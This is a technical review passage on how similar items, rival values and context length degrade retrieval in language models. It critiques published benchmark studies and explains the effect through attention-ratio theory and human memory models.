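In the main experiment, updates to different keys alternate at random. In a sequential version, Wang and Sun gave all the updates for one key before moving to the next. The 13 models they tested failed differently in this version. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Within a family of models, larger ones handled more updates before the drop. According to giantfish-fly, most models below about 600 billion parameters began to confuse old and new values after only 50 to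 100 updates per key, in inputs of fewer than 25,000 tokens.

Shuffling often helps, perhaps partly because it puts the targets closer to the end of the stream, which is the explanation giantfish-fly gives. In a shuffled stream, the last value of a key is on average about 45 entries from the end, however many updates there are. In a sequential stream with 100 updates per key, the average distance is 2,250 entries, because most keys have other keys' blocks after them. A tester who wants sequential order without this added distance can ask only about the last key in the stream.

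The choice between shuffled and sequential order should depend on the material the test is meant to represent. A shuffled stream resembles a monitoring log with many sensors, and a sequential one resembles a file that gives each customer's full history in turn. With sequential order, a slope summarizes the results poorly, and the tester needs closely spaced test levels around the point where performance collapses.

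### One key or all of them

Asking about all 46 keys gives 46 answers from a single input. It also makes the task different from that of the clerk, who asks about one invoice at a time. The model has to write a long list, and each answer becomes part of the context for the next, much as in the experiments on output interference in people.

In another experiment, Wang and Sun gave each key 125 or 350 updates and raised the number of keys to 46. Accuracy again fell roughly log-linearly. Adding keys lengthened both the stream and the list of answers, but accuracy also fell when the input length was fixed and the question asked about more keys. A low score on the full test therefore doesn't mean that a model would do equally badly when asked about one key. Testing that requires asking about one key per run, which takes more runs.

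### Short or long values

In tests with 20 updates per key, Wang and Sun also lengthened the values by joining words, as in "SeascapeGraffitiCeramics". This reduced accuracy faster than adding updates or keys did. Every model's accuracy fell below 40 per cent with ten words per value. With forty, most were close to zero and xAI's Grok 3 was at about 10 per cent.

They conclude that updates, keys and longer values all use up the same limited capacity, which they compare to human working memory. However, similar curves are weak evidence for a shared cause. Long values are also harder to reproduce, because one wrong word makes the answer wrong. A model that copied each word correctly 98 per cent of the time would get only 45 per cent of forty-word values right, even with no competing values. giantfish-fly reports that models fail with long values even at four updates per key, which also suggests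 that copying is part of the problem. A control with long values and only one update per key would measure how much copying errors contribute. Short values are better for testing interference alone.

### First or last value

Wang and Sun ask for the last value, which keeps the search simple. Asking for the seventh of twenty would also require the model to count. The first value is just as easy to define, and asking for it turns the same stream into a test of retroactive interference.

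When Chattaraj and Raj asked 39 models for the first value of each key, average accuracy was 96 per cent with 50 values per key, 73 per cent with 100 and 25 per cent with 300. When they asked for the last value, average accuracy fell from 94 per cent with three values per key to 3 per cent with 300. A tester who asks only for first values could therefore miss most of the problem. Which value a test should ask for depends on how the assistant will be used. A lawyer may need the original terms of a contract, while a nurse may need the latest reading.

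### Model size and context window

Wang and Sun sorted 30 models into four size classes and used a regression to test whether model size or context window length predicted endurance. The endurance score rose by about 0.10 with each step up in size class, while context window length had no significant effect (p = 0.89). Together, the two factors explained 26 per cent of the variance in endurance scores (R² = 0.261).

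The result for context windows is less conclusive than it sounds, because 19 of the 30 models had almost the same window, between 128,000 and 131,000 tokens. For those 19, the text gives the squared rank correlation between model size and endurance as 0.673. A figure in Wang and Sun's later workshop version gives 0.673 as the unsquared correlation, and only the unsquared value fits the reported p-value of 0.0016. If so, size class accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in rank, not 67 per cent.

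The paper calls the 30 models open, but 11 of the 30 models without a reasoning mode in its ranking are closed, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers of the closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the size classes for those models are probably estimates.

Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49 per cent of the variance in endurance for first values but only 6 per cent for last values, a non-significant result. They suggest that their sample included more mixture-of-experts models, whose total size overstates their capacity because they use only part of their parameters for each token. Wang and Sun had also found that such models did no better than conventional ones of similar total size, and often did worse. Chattaraj and Raj's size estimates are also doubtful, since they give GPT-5 nano the same 2,500 billion parameters as GPT-5, although nano is the smallest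 version. Anyone choosing a model for changing data will learn more from a short run of the test than from the model's parameter count or context window.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models with and without reasoning, and reasoning helped in only one pair, two versions of Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. With more than 12 updates, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than the company's V3.

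This comparison is incomplete because the reasoning models reached their output limits, so their results stop at about 100 updates or earlier. Many runs also took longer than 200 seconds, which is why Wang and Sun left these models out of the regression. The workshop version mentions an unlimited reasoning budget but still reports that the output overflowed.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that reasoning models score low on recalling last values. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0. When accuracy is interpolated linearly between the tested levels, a model scores 22.0 if it gets everything right with three values per key and nothing right with ten or more. Yet o1 recalled all the first values even with 300 values per key. Such a sudden drop could come from a misread question or an answer in an unexpected form as easily as from interference. The raw answers could show which of these happened.

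### Newer models

The newest models in Chattaraj and Raj's study date from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 91 per cent of the maximum endurance score for last values, Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 73 per cent, and GPT-5 reached only 53 per cent. A steep fall is therefore not inevitable, even with 46 questions at once.

*When Context Changes*, from September 2026, uses a simpler test with a question about only one variable. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even though it was allowed to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. These results contradict the idea that reasoning can't help against interference, and make it more likely that long answer lists and output limits lowered the reasoning models' scores in the earlier tests.

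Models from 2026 still fail on harder material. The same study gave them warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that move items between 16 slots, then asked what one slot currently held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its attempts hit the output limit. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state instead of the log. But the current value in these logs often depends on a chain of earlier moves, so a model has to calculate it and can't just look for the last entry. A wrong answer may come from an error in that calculation or from competition with old values.

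## Separating the effect of similar items from length and position

In most real material, as in the clerk's session, the number of similar items increases with length. A longer patient record contains more blood-pressure readings, and a search that returns more pages returns more of them on the same subject.

A tester can separate the effect of length from that of similar items by running four versions of the session, all ending with the same question about invoice 1057. In the table, each invoice or office notice is assumed to be 400 tokens long.

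| Version | Text besides invoice 1057 | Tokens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 400 | Baseline |
| B | 19 office notices | 8,000 | Length, compared with A |
| C | 19 other invoices | 8,000 | Similar items, compared with B |
| D | 20 office notices, then the same text as C | 16,000 | Extra length among similar items, compared with C |

The extra notices in version D come first, so invoice 1057 can stay the same distance from the question in B, C and D. Version D is useful because length might make the other invoices more damaging even if it is harmless by itself.

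### Early explanations: position and length

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from either end. Some researchers concluded that the middle is the best part to cut. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) objects that text that is hard for a model to use may still contain the answer.

The position effect doesn't appear in every task. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the AI retrieval company Chroma, describes tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. When the models had to find one sentence in a long text, its position made no notable difference. But when they had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed the different word correctly most often if it came early.

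Moving an item also changes which similar items come before and after it. If the clerk had pasted in invoice 1057 third instead of seventeenth, two invoices would come before it and 17 after, instead of 16 before and three after. Most of the possible interference would then be retroactive instead of proactive. To test position alone, a tester should move the invoice among office notices.

Chroma also found that accuracy fell as the text grew, although the question and the sentence to find stayed the same. The added text came from essays or scientific papers, and Chroma wrote the target sentences to fit their themes. Chroma checked that nothing else in the text answered the question, but lengthening the text still added material on a related theme. When Chroma hid sentences about information retrieval in the essays, models found them more easily than sentences about writing, which matched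 the essays' theme. In the scientific papers, the theme made little difference.

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to isolate length more strictly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put a problem at the start of the context, the question at the end and filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the problem. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24 per cent lower than without the filler.

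Du and colleagues replaced their filler essays with blank spaces, which reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy still fell when they moved the problem next to the question, so the distance between the two can't be the whole explanation. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model couldn't attend to it but still counted its positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 percentage points on the multiple-choice problems. On another task, which required adding three of 50 listed numbers, its accuracy fell from 97 to 47 per cent. The other 47 numbers stayed visible throughout, so even this test didn't remove all similar items.

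Blank spaces reduced the performance of larger models less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell by seven points while Gemini 2.0's rose by six, and both models still added the three numbers correctly every time.

### Changing the content at a fixed length

In November 2026, Liu compared the equivalents of versions A, B and C in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The short context contained only the question and the sentence with the secret code. Three longer contexts, all the same length, surrounded that sentence with neutral filler, competing sentences or masked filler.

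Neutral filler had little effect on accuracy. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code in 96 to 100 per cent of trials with every kind of neutral filler Liu used, but in only 11 to 21 per cent with competing sentences. Three of the other four models also handled neutral filler well up to about 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had dropped to 91 per cent at 2,048 tokens.

Most of the drop in scores came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, all five models scored 97 to 100 per cent when every competing sentence was about another noun, but only 25 to 52 per cent when at least one was about the same noun.

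Liu also measured how much each added rival reduced the probability of the right code. The loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability in the short context to that in the longer one, so a loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two, 2.48 with three and 3.45 with six or more. One rival reduced the probability to about a quarter of its short-context level, and six or more reduced it to about 3 per cent of that level. The first rival caused the largest increase in loss, and the loss continued to rise with more rivals.

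The average number of rivals also rose with context length, from about three at 2,048 tokens to about 50 at 32,768. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one. The low scores at 8,000 tokens and above therefore don't isolate the effect of sentences about other nouns.

A more serious problem is that the prompt, as Liu describes it, doesn't indicate which code is right. If two sentences give different codes for the river, even a careful person would have to guess when asked "What is the secret code of the river?" Part of the loss may therefore come from the ambiguity of the question. The clerk's case is clearer because the supplier's new total arrives later and is explicitly a correction.

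### Does masked filler measure length?

Liu repeated the masking test on multiple-choice questions with two models, and scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, similar to the earlier result. But in the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was masked and did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Visible filler adds as many positions as masked filler and can also distract the model, so if length were the cause, it should have lowered the score at least as much.

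Liu's explanation is that masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. This is a good reason to avoid masking as a length control for retrieval. The case is weaker for reasoning, because Liu compared masked and visible filler on the multiple-choice questions only at 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent without filler, 57.5 per cent with visible neutral text and 53.9 per cent with masked text. It scored only 36 per cent with blank spaces, so spaces aren't a neutral filler either.

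Filler made of ordinary prose can also lower accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used two kinds of filler in a test where one passage held the answer to a factual question. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B answered 66 per cent of questions correctly when the filler repeated a few short sentences, but only 24 per cent when it was random Wikipedia passages. A tester should therefore try at least two kinds of filler before attributing a loss of accuracy to length.

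### How many competitors it takes

Gao and colleagues also varied the share of "hard" distractors while keeping the total length fixed. The hard distractors were passages that a keyword search ranked as relevant to the question, after a language model had removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the text was filler. They tested 200 questions for each combination of dataset, length and share.

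In 128,000-token contexts with repeated filler, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87 per cent of one set of questions correctly without hard distractors, 72.5 per cent when they made up a tenth of the distractor text, and 62 per cent when they made up all of it. The first tenth thus caused 58 per cent of the total loss, compared with the 10 per cent it would have caused if every passage had done equal harm. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the first tenth caused the entire loss.

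A tenth of a 128,000-token context is still about 100 passages. With about ten hard passages, the same model's accuracy fell from 87 to 85.5 per cent on the first set, but from 70 to 60 per cent on HotpotQA. A tenth of a 4,000-token context is about three passages, which caused no loss on the first set. Testers should therefore report the number of hard passages as well as their share.

The steep early loss also affects how to interpret a study with a less complete control. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 passages of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. With that passage alone, Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5 per cent of questions. This fell to 24.5 per cent when 19 closely related passages were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages raised it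 only to 30.5 per cent.

Repantis and colleagues conclude that related passages reduce performance by more than their length alone would, although replacing all but four of the 19 recovered only six of the 28 lost points. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 4.5 of 29.5 points, which could be due to chance, and it recovered none when the passages were 80 words long. Length may explain most of the remaining loss, or the four related passages left in the context may have been enough to cause it. Replacing all 19 would help show which explanation is right.

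In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) placed one sentence containing a secret code among 50 others, then replaced some of the others with decoys that had the same wording but a different number. The table gives Gemma 3 4B's accuracy over 15 trials for each number of decoys. The last column gives the accuracy expected from choosing at random among the target and the decoys.

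| Decoys | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

With 15 trials, one answer changes the accuracy by nearly seven points, so the small rises at three and ten decoys mean little. The results are close to random choice throughout. Since only the number distinguishes a decoy from the target, the model may have found all the candidates and had no basis for choosing between them. In the same task, Ghaffari and colleagues added up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler, about 5,400 tokens, and the model made no errors.

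### What "similar" means in these studies

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use "similar" for different relationships between the target and the other text.

| What the other text shares with the target | Example | Effect at a fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| The key, but with another value | A second code for the river | Accuracy of 25 to 52 per cent with at least one rival (Liu) |
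| The format, but with another key | A code for another noun | Almost none up to 2,048 tokens (Liu); 11 points lost by Claude Sonnet 4 at about 20,000 tokens (Ghaffari and colleagues) |
| The format and part of the name | The castle of someone with the same surname | No loss for Claude Sonnet 4, two points for GPT-4.1 (Ghaffari and colleagues) |
| The topic | A related passage without the right answer | 25 points lost by Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens (Gao and colleagues) |

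The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from a test with 300 records, in which every name belonged to a different character or shared the target's surname. When all records had the same format, the model answered 32 of 36 questions correctly, compared with 51 of 51 when the other records were about unrelated objects. More than a third of the calls to this model failed for technical reasons, so the remaining trials may not be representative. GPT-4.1 completed every call and got 58 of 60 right in the same-format condition. In its two errors, it cited the right record but gave the wrong answer, which suggests it had found the record.

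Sentences in an identical format do almost no harm in Liu's study, while loosely related passages do a lot in the study by Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is how the questions are worded. Liu repeats the wording of the target sentence, so the noun alone singles it out. Gao and colleagues word their questions differently from the passages, and the hard distractors share words with the questions, so the model has to work out which passage answers the question. A distractor without the right answer can still contain a plausible wrong one, such as the release date of another film by the same director.

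Chroma found that accuracy fell faster with length when the target sentence was less similar to the question. Adding four near matches to the target, such as advice from a "college professor" instead of a "college classmate", also reduced accuracy more in longer texts. Length is therefore another possible reason for the difference between the studies. On the same question set, a context full of topical passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 6.5 points at 4,000 tokens, compared with 25 points at 128,000.

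The effect of the clerk's other invoices therefore depends on how clearly the question identifies the right one. Even the exact number may be a weaker cue than "river", because 1047 and 1057 differ by only one digit, while Liu's nouns are different words. A tester could compare a session in which the other invoice numbers are close to 1057 with an otherwise identical session in which they are numbers such as 8263.

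### Asking for more answers at the same length

Wang and Sun also ran a fixed-length experiment to show that interference does not depend on length. The stream always contained 46 keys, each updated 125 times, or 350 times in a second version. Only the number of keys in the question varied, from one to 46. Accuracy fell steadily as this number rose. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, got almost everything right with two keys and less than 5 per cent right with 46.

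Length can't explain this drop, because the stream was the same whether the question asked about two keys or 46. Interference from earlier values can't fully explain it either. Each target had at least 124 earlier values for the same key in both cases, yet Maverick still picked out the last value almost every time when asked about two keys. Part of the drop probably comes from having to give many answers.

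Wang and Sun argue instead that the keys in the question compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. The experiment fits that view, but the model could also be losing its place in a long list or confusing its earlier answers with the next one. The models in Chattaraj and Raj's study did well on the full list when each key had only three values, so a long list alone doesn't always cause failure.

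A further control would separate the explanations by removing the old values while keeping the stream the same length. With 125 updates for each of the 46 keys, the stream has 5,750 entries. A tester could give each key a single value and fill the other 5,704 entries with keys that the question never mentions. If accuracy still fell as the question asked about more keys, old values for the same key couldn't be the reason. If accuracy stayed high, the old values would have to be part of the explanation.

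### Shortening the context without losing the answer

The results so far come mostly from small or older models. In August 2026, Arjmandi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, as well as GPT-5.5, by shortening contexts to a quarter of their length. One version cut out the middle regardless of what it contained. The other cut only text that wasn't needed for the answer.

On BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through the text of books, cutting the middle of the input lowered GPT-5.5's score by 61 points. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the cut left all the facts in place in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When Arjmandi removed only book text, Haiku gained eight points and Sonnet ten. Opus and GPT-5.5 gained one or two points, which could be chance. Unrelated text therefore measurably lowered the scores of the two smaller Claude models but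 had little effect on the other two. The inputs were fairly short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens.

In another of Arjmandi's tests, MRCR, a user makes the same request several times in a long conversation and gets a different reply each time. The model then has to reproduce one particular reply. Arjmandi shortened the context by removing other turns but kept all the identical requests and their replies. Sonnet's score fell by 11 points and Opus's by six, though the fall for Opus could be chance. Haiku's rose by 20 points, but with only 50 conversations this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

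If length had been the main obstacle for Sonnet and Opus, removing so much text should have helped. The result fits the idea that the identical requests cause the difficulty, but doesn't prove it, because their number never varied. Arjmandi suggests that Sonnet's score fell because the removed turns contained useful conversational context. A stronger test would also remove the identical requests one at a time and replace each with an unrelated turn of the same length.

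Chroma compared full conversation histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that kept only the relevant text. Every model did better on the extracts, but the extracts removed both the length and the distractors, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

Rivals may affect the best models less than they affected Liu's. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-5 always found a variable's current value among 256 old ones. That question had one clear answer, unlike those in the secret-code tasks. A useful next test would give frontier models a prompt containing rivals and a clear rule for choosing between them, such as "use the latest total", and compare the results with those from a prompt of the same length without rivals.

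### Where length still does harm

Neutral text can lower some models' scores even on simple questions. Gao and colleagues used repeated sentences as the only filler and increased the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On questions with a single relevant passage, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 89 to 87 per cent, while Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 76 to 55.5 per cent. Liu's near-perfect scores with neutral filler therefore don't carry over to all small models, question types and lengths.

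On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the larger Llama model's accuracy also fell, from 86.5 to 70 per cent, as the repeated filler grew. No related passages were added, so competition from them can't explain the loss. Unlike masking, visible filler leaves no gap in the position numbers. This result is therefore better evidence than the earlier masking results that length can harm reasoning.

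Opus 4.7 shows a similar difference on BABILong. On questions that need one fact, it scored 95 to 100 per cent both without book text and with 32,000 tokens of it. On questions that need two facts, it got 18 of 20 right without book text but seven or eight of 20 with it. Arjmandi limited the Claude models to 256 tokens per answer, which left little room for step-by-step reasoning, so a higher limit might have reduced the loss.

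The BABILong stories also move people and objects from room to room, so old locations remain in the context and can be confused with the current ones. The book text may make it harder for a model to combine the facts, or it may make it harder to reject the old locations. Removing the outdated locations while keeping the same amount of book text would help distinguish these two explanations.

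## Why similar items compete for retrieval

In the fixed-length tests, a few similar items often hurt retrieval more than thousands of tokens of neutral filler. The attention formula in language models and some theories of human recall both predict this, because they divide one item's match to the cue by the total match of all the items.

### The same ratio in people and in models

In 1981 Raaijmakers and Shiffrin published a theory of human recall called SAM, short for "search of associative memory". Each stored memory has a strength, which expresses how well it matches the current cue. The chance that a person's search lands on a particular memory is:

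strength of that memory ÷ summed strength of all memories

Suppose someone has learned *house–rent* and *house–lease*, and the cue "house" has a strength of 2 for *rent* and 6 for *lease*. The probability of retrieving *lease* is 6/8, or 75 per cent. If extra practice raises *rent* to 6, that probability falls to 50 per cent, although the strength of *lease* has not changed.

After selecting a memory in SAM, the person must still recover the word from it. The chance of recovery depends on the memory's own strength, regardless of its competitors. If recovery fails, the person keeps searching until they give up.

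When there are several cues, the SAM model multiplies their strengths. One cue is always the person's surroundings and state of mind, which drift over time. In 1988 Mensink and Raaijmakers used this drift to explain why proactive interference grows with delay. Just after a person studies the second list, their surroundings and state of mind match that list best. Days later they match both lists about equally, so answers from the first list compete more strongly with those from the second.

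ACT-R, another theory of memory, contains a similar division in logarithmic form. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) gives the strength of the link from a cue to a fact as S − ln(fan), where S is a maximum and the fan is the number of facts that share the cue. Taking the exponential turns the subtraction into division by the fan. If four facts share the name "Hartmann", each link has a quarter of the weight it would have alone.

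A language model computes its ratio in attention heads, units that work in parallel within each layer. For every token, a head computes an address and some content. Engineers call these the key vector and the value vector, in a different sense from the key and value of an update. At the point where the model is about to write, the head also computes a query. The score of each earlier token measures how well its address matches the query, and the token's attention weight is:

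e^(score of that token) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The evidence's share of attention is the total attention weight on the tokens that hold the right answer. If we treat e^(score) as strength, this share follows SAM's formula. SAM's rule for combining several cues also carries over, because multiplying strengths is equivalent to adding scores.

A shared formula is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because Luce had already proposed the same ratio in 1959 as a general rule for many kinds of choice. But any system that uses this ratio will have certain weaknesses, which a small calculation can show.

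### Rivals and filler in numbers

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, each neutral token scores 0, and each rival scores 9.5.

| Other tokens in the context | Attention share of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral | 0.957 |
| 1,000 neutral, 1 rival | 0.605 |
| 1,000 neutral, 2 rivals | 0.443 |
| 1,000 neutral, 5 rivals | 0.245 |
| 2,000 neutral, 5 rivals | 0.243 |
| 100,000 neutral | 0.181 |

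Five competing tokens reduce the evidence's share of attention from 0.96 to about 0.25, even though the evidence still has the highest score. Adding another thousand neutral tokens then barely changes that share. Attention weight grows exponentially with score, so one competing token with a score of 9.5 has as much weight as 13,360 neutral tokens with a score of 0.

In the last row, a hundred thousand neutral tokens reduce the share more than five rivals do. The formula therefore allows for an effect of length, whose size depends on how far the neutral tokens score below the evidence.

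### Why the first few distractors do most harm

In the table, the first rival costs the evidence 35 percentage points of attention and the second only 16. Gao and colleagues derive this pattern for a context of fixed length in which a proportion p of the distractor text is hard and the rest is filler. The attention share of the target passage is:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the weight the distractor text would have, relative to the target, if it were all filler, and b is the weight it would have if it were all hard. The term c covers the question and instructions. Hard text scores higher, so b is larger than a.

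If D is the denominator, the slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D². It is always negative, so more hard text always lowers the share. The second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D³, is always positive, so the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening. It flattens because each hard passage adds the same amount to D, which lowers the share most when D is small.

To check that b is much larger than a, Gao and colleagues measured scores in the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that attend most to the target, about 1 to 2 per cent of all heads. The target scored 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard distractors. The two gaps differed by 5.83 on average, which gives each hard token about 340 times the weight of a filler token. When a tenth of the distractor text is hard, that tenth receives about 97 per cent of the attention that goes to distractors.

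These gaps allow a rough estimate of the curve. The estimate uses 128,000 tokens of distractor text, a target passage of 125 tokens, and gaps of 8.5 for filler and 2.5 for hard text. It ignores the question and instructions. The target's share is 0.83 with no hard text, 0.10 when a tenth of the distractor text is hard, and 0.01 when all of it is. The first tenth causes 89 per cent of the total fall. This calculation includes the length of the target, which Gao and colleagues leave out of their formula. Their formula gives much smaller shares but a similar curve.

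The fall in accuracy was less concentrated at the start. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the first tenth of hard text caused 58 per cent of the total loss of accuracy on one set of questions. Accuracy need not follow attention closely, because a model may answer correctly as long as the share of attention stays above some minimum. The first distractors could bring the share close to that minimum without causing an error, and a later one could then cause many.

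### Why more candidates require a larger margin

Gao and colleagues give every hard token the same average score, but actual scores vary, and because of the exponential, a few unusually high ones can outweigh all the rest. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore look at the highest score among N distractors, which tends to rise with N, just as the tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of ten.

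Their theorem assumes that a model does no better than some base rate, such as guessing, when the evidence receives less than a minimum share of attention. If that minimum is one half, a single distractor that outscores the evidence is enough to push the evidence's share below it. If the distractor scores follow a normal distribution and the evidence scores three standard deviations above their mean, any one distractor scores below the evidence with probability Φ(3), or 0.99865. The probability that all N distractors do so is Φ(3)^N.

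| Number of distractors | Probability that none outscores the evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |

If the base rate is zero, accuracy can't exceed these figures. It can be lower, because many distractors that each score below the evidence can together outweigh it, as the five rivals did.

To keep accuracy from falling as the number of distractors, N, grows, the evidence must outscore the mean distractor by a wider margin. The required margin grows slowly, roughly as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the distractor scores. Keeping a 0.87 probability that the evidence outscores every distractor takes a margin of 3.0 standard deviations with 100 distractors, 3.6 with 1,000 and 4.2 with 10,000.

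The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The distractor scores are independent and come from the same normal distribution.
- Only one item holds the answer, and its score has a fixed upper limit.
- A single attention step decides whether the model finds the item.
- Below the minimum share, the model does no better than the base rate.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the first assumption on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B with 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. They couldn't recover the raw scores, so they used the logarithm of the attention each sentence received. The scores weren't normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they weren't independent in either model.

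With 20, 50 and 100 sentences, the average maximum score in Llama 3 was 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 standard units, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 given by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of sentences. Gemma 3 was also close with 20 and 100 sentences but reached 4.18 with 50. The good fit for Llama 3 is partly a coincidence, because √(2 ln N) is accurate only for very large N. If the scores were normally distributed, the average maximum would be about 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51. Real scores have more extreme values than the normal distribution the theorem assumes, which makes high-scoring distractors more likely.

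Gemma 3 nevertheless answered all 30 questions in this test correctly, because the distractors were ordinary filler. Ghaffari and colleagues say that N should count only "effective" distractors, those likely to score close to the evidence. This is reasonable, but it makes the theorem hard to refute, because a tester who can't count effective distractors before seeing the errors can choose a count that fits any result.

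In a test with decoys, GPT-4o got all ten answers right among 100 sentences and eight of ten among 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. The theorem's curve fits these results only with a base rate of 78 per cent, which is far too high for guessing among several decoys. The square-root rule is better evidence of the general direction of the effect than of how accurate any particular model will be.

### How well attention share predicts errors

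Liu measured attention and accuracy in the same 126,473 trials, on five models with contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. For each setting, Liu chose the eight heads that put the most attention on the evidence in the short context, then averaged the share of their attention that went to the evidence in the longer contexts. The average share was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short contexts, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 among competing sentences.

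The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in loss, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the logarithm of context length. After accounting for the share, the number of rivals explained at most four more percentage points. The ratio predicts this result if rivals interfere mainly by drawing attention away from the evidence.

The comparison is somewhat biased against length, which varied only fourfold while the share of attention varied widely, because a predictor that hardly varies can't explain much variance. Liu's longer contexts, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, have the same limitation. For SmolLM2, whose contexts ranged up to 8,000 tokens, length explained 18 per cent of the variance and the share of attention explained 45 per cent.

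In contexts without rivals, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance, although there was little loss to explain. The probability of the right answer also wasn't proportional to the share of attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fitted slope of 2.22 means that halving the share cuts the probability to about a fifth rather than half. The loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

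As Liu acknowledges, this evidence does not prove that the loss of attention causes the errors. Similar items might reduce the correct item's share of attention and separately disrupt a later stage of processing. The share would then predict errors without causing them. A causal test has to change the attention while keeping the text the same.

*When Context Changes* tests whether attention to old values causes errors in dialogues where a user's preference changes. The researchers raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. This corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama 3.1 8B without disturbing any answer that was already right. Changing random heads or positions helped less. In Qwen2.5-14B, a cruder version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 errors. Attention to old values is therefore a cause of errors in some models, but it is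 unclear how much it contributes to errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

To locate the failure more precisely, the researchers in the same study paired 120 failed prompts with versions in which the earlier statements concerned a different variable, so that nothing competed with the current value. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one. Copying the late internal states restored 78 per cent of the right answer's lead over the old value, while copying the early and middle states restored none of it. Copying only the addresses of the old values restored 49 per cent. Much of the failure therefore came from how well the old values matched the query.

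### How a model ties a value to its key

The ratio is calculated from the scores, so it doesn't explain why the query "invoice 1057" should match the figure $2,315, when nothing in the figure refers to the invoice.

Similar items compete partly because a token's address contains information from the text before it. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Anna Oslo". An early layer adds "Anna" to the address at the position of "Oslo". When "Anna" appears again, a later layer matches it to that address and copies "Oslo". Researchers call this an induction circuit. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar circuit in a transformer that does arithmetic with variables, where each number attends to the variable just before it.

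Cheng and colleagues tested whether the address is what matters by damaging the carrying step in several models and then restoring only the address. In Qwen3.5-4B, the damage reduced the right answer's lead over a distractor, and restoring the address recovered 98 per cent of the loss.

The token just before a value isn't always enough to identify it. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so the address used to retrieve each city has to include the name as well. In a set of twenty invoices, every total may follow the same words, "Total due: $", while the invoice number is several lines above. If the address of each total doesn't include the invoice number, all twenty totals match the query about equally well. Cheng and colleagues found that a small test model could use a distinguishing word only if the word was within range of the model's local layer. In models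 with more such layers, one layer can pass the word on to the next.

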